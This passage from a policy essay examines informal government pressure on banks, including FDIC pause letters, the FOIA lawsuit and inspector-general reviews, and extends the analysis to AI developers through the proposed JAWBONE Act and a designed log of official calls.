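The FDIC wrote its policy itself and could withdraw it. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, who had asked for the policy, told The Washington Times (2015) that he would still seek a law that also covered other agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives passed his bill 395–2 in December 2017, as ABA Banking Journal's *House Passes Bill Preventing Future ‘Choke Point’ Efforts* (2017) reports. The text it passed covered any agency that "formally or informally requests or orders" an account closure. The agency would have needed a material reason beyond reputation risk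 alone and would have had to give the bank a written justification. The bill died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Financial Institution Customer Protection Act of 2017* (2017).

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2023) objected that the word "informally" could turn an ordinary fraud warning into a request that needed legal justification. If a regulator told banks that a certain pattern of returned debits often indicates theft, and banks then closed accounts that showed the pattern, the agency might have to defend its warning as though it had requested each closure. Congress could avoid this by covering only requests about a named customer, but that would exclude the FDIC's 2011 list of risky merchants, because it named types of business rather than individual customers.

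A draft bill that Senator Thom Tillis published in October 2025 would limit when regulators may require account closures, according to Winston & Strawn's *Debanking Developments*. It would also forbid banks to refuse customers except in listed circumstances, such as when a federal agency gives a "valid regulatory reason". This could give banks a legal motive to ask their regulators for written reasons, which no earlier rule did.

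The proposal most relevant to AI developers is the *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in June. It would forbid federal officials from coercing broadcasters, online services or AI providers into changing lawful expression. It would also require agencies to log their communications, including spoken ones, with these companies about such expression, and to send new entries to a central portal at least every 120 days. A public website would summarise each entry and identify every request to change content, "whether implied or express".

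The bill would also help with the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who could not show that officials had caused their losses. When the government asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge could first allow up to 30 days of limited evidence-gathering and extend it once by the same length. The sponsors argue partly that private communications between officials and companies are hard to uncover, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*. The committee's agenda scheduled the bill for consideration on 16 September 2026 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

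The log depends on "reasonable efforts, including employee self-reporting", so an improper threat made by telephone would be logged only if the official who made it reported it. The log would do more to restrain officials who think their requests are proper, as the Chicago director apparently did. It would not cover pressure on banks, or a demand that an AI developer favour a particular business partner, because neither concerns expression.

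### The lawsuit over the pause letters

The FDIC asked banks by letter to halt crypto activity, so outsiders could at least request the letters. The crypto exchange Coinbase did so through a research firm, History Associates, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The FDIC withheld the letters entirely. One of the exemptions covers records related to bank examinations and has no time limit.

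History Associates sued on 27 June 2024. Getting the letters took repeated court orders, according to the court record, which Coinbase has posted online. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ordered the FDIC to list the disputed letters and justify withholding them. In November she told it to produce 23 letters with redactions. She then read four of the originals and complained of an apparent "lack of good-faith effort", writing that the agency could not "blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition". She ordered new redactions in December, and in January 2025 she gave the FDIC until 7 February to hand over any other pause letters.

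The FDIC (2025) told the plaintiff's lawyers that by 14 March it had found and partly released 185 documents, totalling 752 pages. It had also reduced its redactions "in the spirit of increasing transparency". Its leadership had changed in January, and the new acting chairman had opposed the crypto policy, so the agency had less reason to protect the letters. But Reyes had issued her first three orders while the old leadership was still in office. The case settled in February 2026, after six releases of records. The FDIC paid $188,440 in legal fees and changed how it handles requests.

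This success was slow and unusual. The first pause letters dated from March 2022, almost three years before most of the records came out, and the country's largest crypto exchange backed the plaintiff. A fireworks retailer could not easily pay for such a case, even with some hope of recovering its fees. Requests without a lawsuit can also be slow. According to the FDIC's *FY 2026 FOIA Log* (2026), History Associates asked in November 2024 for the FDIC's exchanges with other agencies about a 2023 crypto statement, and got a partial answer sixteen months later.

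A FOIA request also can't obtain a record that nobody made. The same log lists a request from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for records of calls between the FDIC and the White House Situation Room over four years. The FDIC answered that it had no such records. There may have been no calls, or no one may have kept a record of them.

Access to bank records could narrow again. Business groups argue in a pending federal appeal that FOIA exempts an independent monitor's report on a financial institution's compliance (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Leopold v. DOJ*, 2026).

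### Publishing everything after a fixed delay

Delayed disclosure would let outsiders see an agency's confidential records without suing. The agency would publish them after a set number of years unless it could justify keeping a particular passage secret. The Federal Reserve already releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, and the Bank of England does so after eight.

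The Federal Reserve's experience suggests how disclosure can reduce candour. It had recorded its policy committee's meetings since the 1970s, but most members learned that it kept the transcripts only in 1993, when it agreed to publish them. In a 2018 study, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared meetings before and after that change. Afterwards, less experienced members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, came better prepared and cited more data. But when the committee discussed what to do, they joined in less and sounded more like the chairman.

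The second effect would be a serious drawback in bank supervision. FDIC officials in the payday lending cases were already acting on what they thought their leaders wanted, and publication might make junior examiners more reluctant to disagree in writing. But an examiner who had objected would have proof of it. ABA Banking Journal reported that in the refund loan cases, the FDIC did not document its examiners' objections to lowering two banks' ratings.

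The length of the disclosure delay determines which officials voters can hold to account. A US presidential election comes about 45 months after the previous inauguration. With a five-year delay, voters would learn nothing about the current term before that election. With a two-year delay, they could read about contacts from roughly the first 21 months. With the JAWBONE Act's 120-day reporting interval, they would see contacts from most of the term, though the bill sets no deadline for posting entries after the portal receives them.

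The risk to stability from disclosing a supervisory record depends more on its contents than on its age. News of a cash shortage can start a run, but news that an examiner dislikes a customer almost certainly can't. A single delay for all supervisory records would therefore be too short for some and needlessly long for others. It would make more sense to publish requests about customers within months and assessments of a bank's finances after several years.

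Delayed disclosure also does little for the customer. A retailer that learns after five years why it lost its account may already have gone out of business or missed the deadline to sue.

### What an inspector general can find

Federal law gives inspectors general access to their own agency's records, so they can review them without waiting for publication. They can also subpoena documents from companies. Most cannot compel testimony from people outside the government, including former officials. This is a weakness when the pressure was oral, because a retired official who applied it can decline an interview.

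The results also depend on the kind of inquiry. The 2015 audit left conflicting accounts unresolved, as Davis Polk later complained, while the inquiry into refund loans identified who had pressed for lower ratings. The FDIC OIG (2015) also investigated whether an FDIC lawyer had lied to Congress, and concluded that the lawyer had not knowingly or wilfully given materially false testimony. Because that investigation concerned one person's testimony, it could not show how widely the FDIC had pressed banks.

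Wainstein's letter suggests why the office began with an audit. Audit reports carry authority because they follow formal standards, and Congress was used to receiving them. The staff also knew of no allegations against individuals at the time. They already knew that the FDIC's leaders disfavoured payday lending, so they apparently saw no need to ask who was responsible. This was a mistake, because an inquiry into informal pressure has to trace an agency's shared attitude to its source.

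A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as long as Congress gets 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without meeting this requirement. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Reyes, who was also hearing the pause-letter case, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight, because the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

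### Complaints and appeals

A bank under pressure can also complain to an ombudsman, an official who handles grievances against the agency. When the FDIC adopted its writing policy, it opened a telephone line and an email address for banks that thought its staff were breaking the rules, and promised confidentiality (FDIC 2015). Confidentiality protects a bank that complains about a common practice, but it does little for the only bank that an official asked to drop a particular customer, because the official would know who had complained.

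A 1994 law required each federal banking agency to set up an appeals process for supervisory decisions and protect banks from retaliation. Julie Hill found in a 2015 law review article that banks seldom used the process. This may be because examiners make few mistakes or settle disputes informally, or because banks fear retaliation or expect to lose. Two of the three refund-loan banks did appeal their ratings, and the FDIC ended the appeals by filing formal charges.

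An agency can also reverse its decisions about independent review. The FDIC opened a separate appeals office in December 2021 and abolished it in May 2022, returning appeals to a committee that included members of the FDIC's board. In July 2025, under new leadership, it proposed bringing the office back.

### A log for one call to an AI developer

In the invented example used earlier, an official tells an AI developer that confirming its fix for a flaw that let its model write viruses could take two days or 22, then complains about the model's answers on the President's new shipyard.

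A workable design would require the official and the developer to write separate notes of each call. Each note would record who spoke, what the official asked for and which legal power the official cited. Both sides would send their notes within two days to a register that neither the overseer nor the developer controls. A request missing from the official's note would have no standing in the review. Different readers would see the notes at different times.

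| When | Who can read it | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Within two days | The overseer's lawyers and inspector general, and the senior member of each party on one congressional committee | Both sides' full notes |
| After 120 days | The public | The agency, company and date, the kind of request, and whether the company complied |
| After two years | The public | The full notes, except details that are still dangerous |
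| No fixed date | The inspector general and the two committee members | Working attacks, test questions and classified facts, with a written reason for secrecy that the agency must renew every two years |

The early readers matter because the developer can't wait two years for help. Including both parties makes it harder for a friendly committee chairman to suppress the entry. The JAWBONE Act includes many of these safeguards, such as yearly access for the leaders of two committees and audits by inspectors general every two years. It also lets companies complain "without retaliation", though it sets no penalty for retaliating. But it does not require a company to keep its own record, so there would be no company record to compare with the official's.

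A determined official would leave the shipyard out of her note and hope that the developer did too. The design would then depend on the developer reporting the call. Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of reporting any one improper call. An official who makes one call will probably get away with it, but if she makes ten, the chance that at least one is reported is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That assumes the companies decide independently, but they may all fear the same official. She could also send the message through an investor or a former colleague, which a log of official contacts would not record.

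Firms that are afraid to report pressure are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, a 5-percentage-point rise in the chance of the long delay had an expected cost of $12 million, against $3 million for changing the answer. Suppose reporting the call carried the same risk, and a company that concealed it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The fine for concealment would then have to exceed $120 million to make reporting cheaper, which would be hard to justify when the company is the victim of a threat.

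A deadline would work better. Suppose the overseer had to confirm the fix within five days, unless a second official from another agency approved an extension in writing. Without an extension, the longest delay beyond the usual two days would be three days, which would cost the developer $36 million at $12 million a day. A 5-point increase in the chance of that delay has an expected cost of $1.8 million, less than the $3 million it would cost to change the answer, so the developer would do better to refuse and report the call. Limiting what the official can do to the company therefore makes the log more reliable. However, reviewers with a good reason to take longer would have to persuade the second official.

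The virus flaw is easy to keep secret, because the entry published after 120 days can record that the overseer asked for a repair without describing how the attack worked. The shipyard remark needs no protection. But the official could claim that her whole conversation was classified. The JAWBONE Act partly addresses this by excluding a communication only "to the extent" that it contains properly classified information, so the political part would still belong in the log. Someone with a security clearance would have to check which parts she withheld as classified.

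Disclosure is harder when the request itself is secret. If the NSA asks a company to stop studying a particular code, a foreign government could learn from even a one-line public entry where to look for a weakness. Publication would have to wait, perhaps for years, and until then the only outsiders who knew about the request would be the inspector general and two members of Congress. They could object in private or question the agency's reasons, but the president can dismiss the inspector general, and the two members would have to keep the secret even if they thought the request was political.
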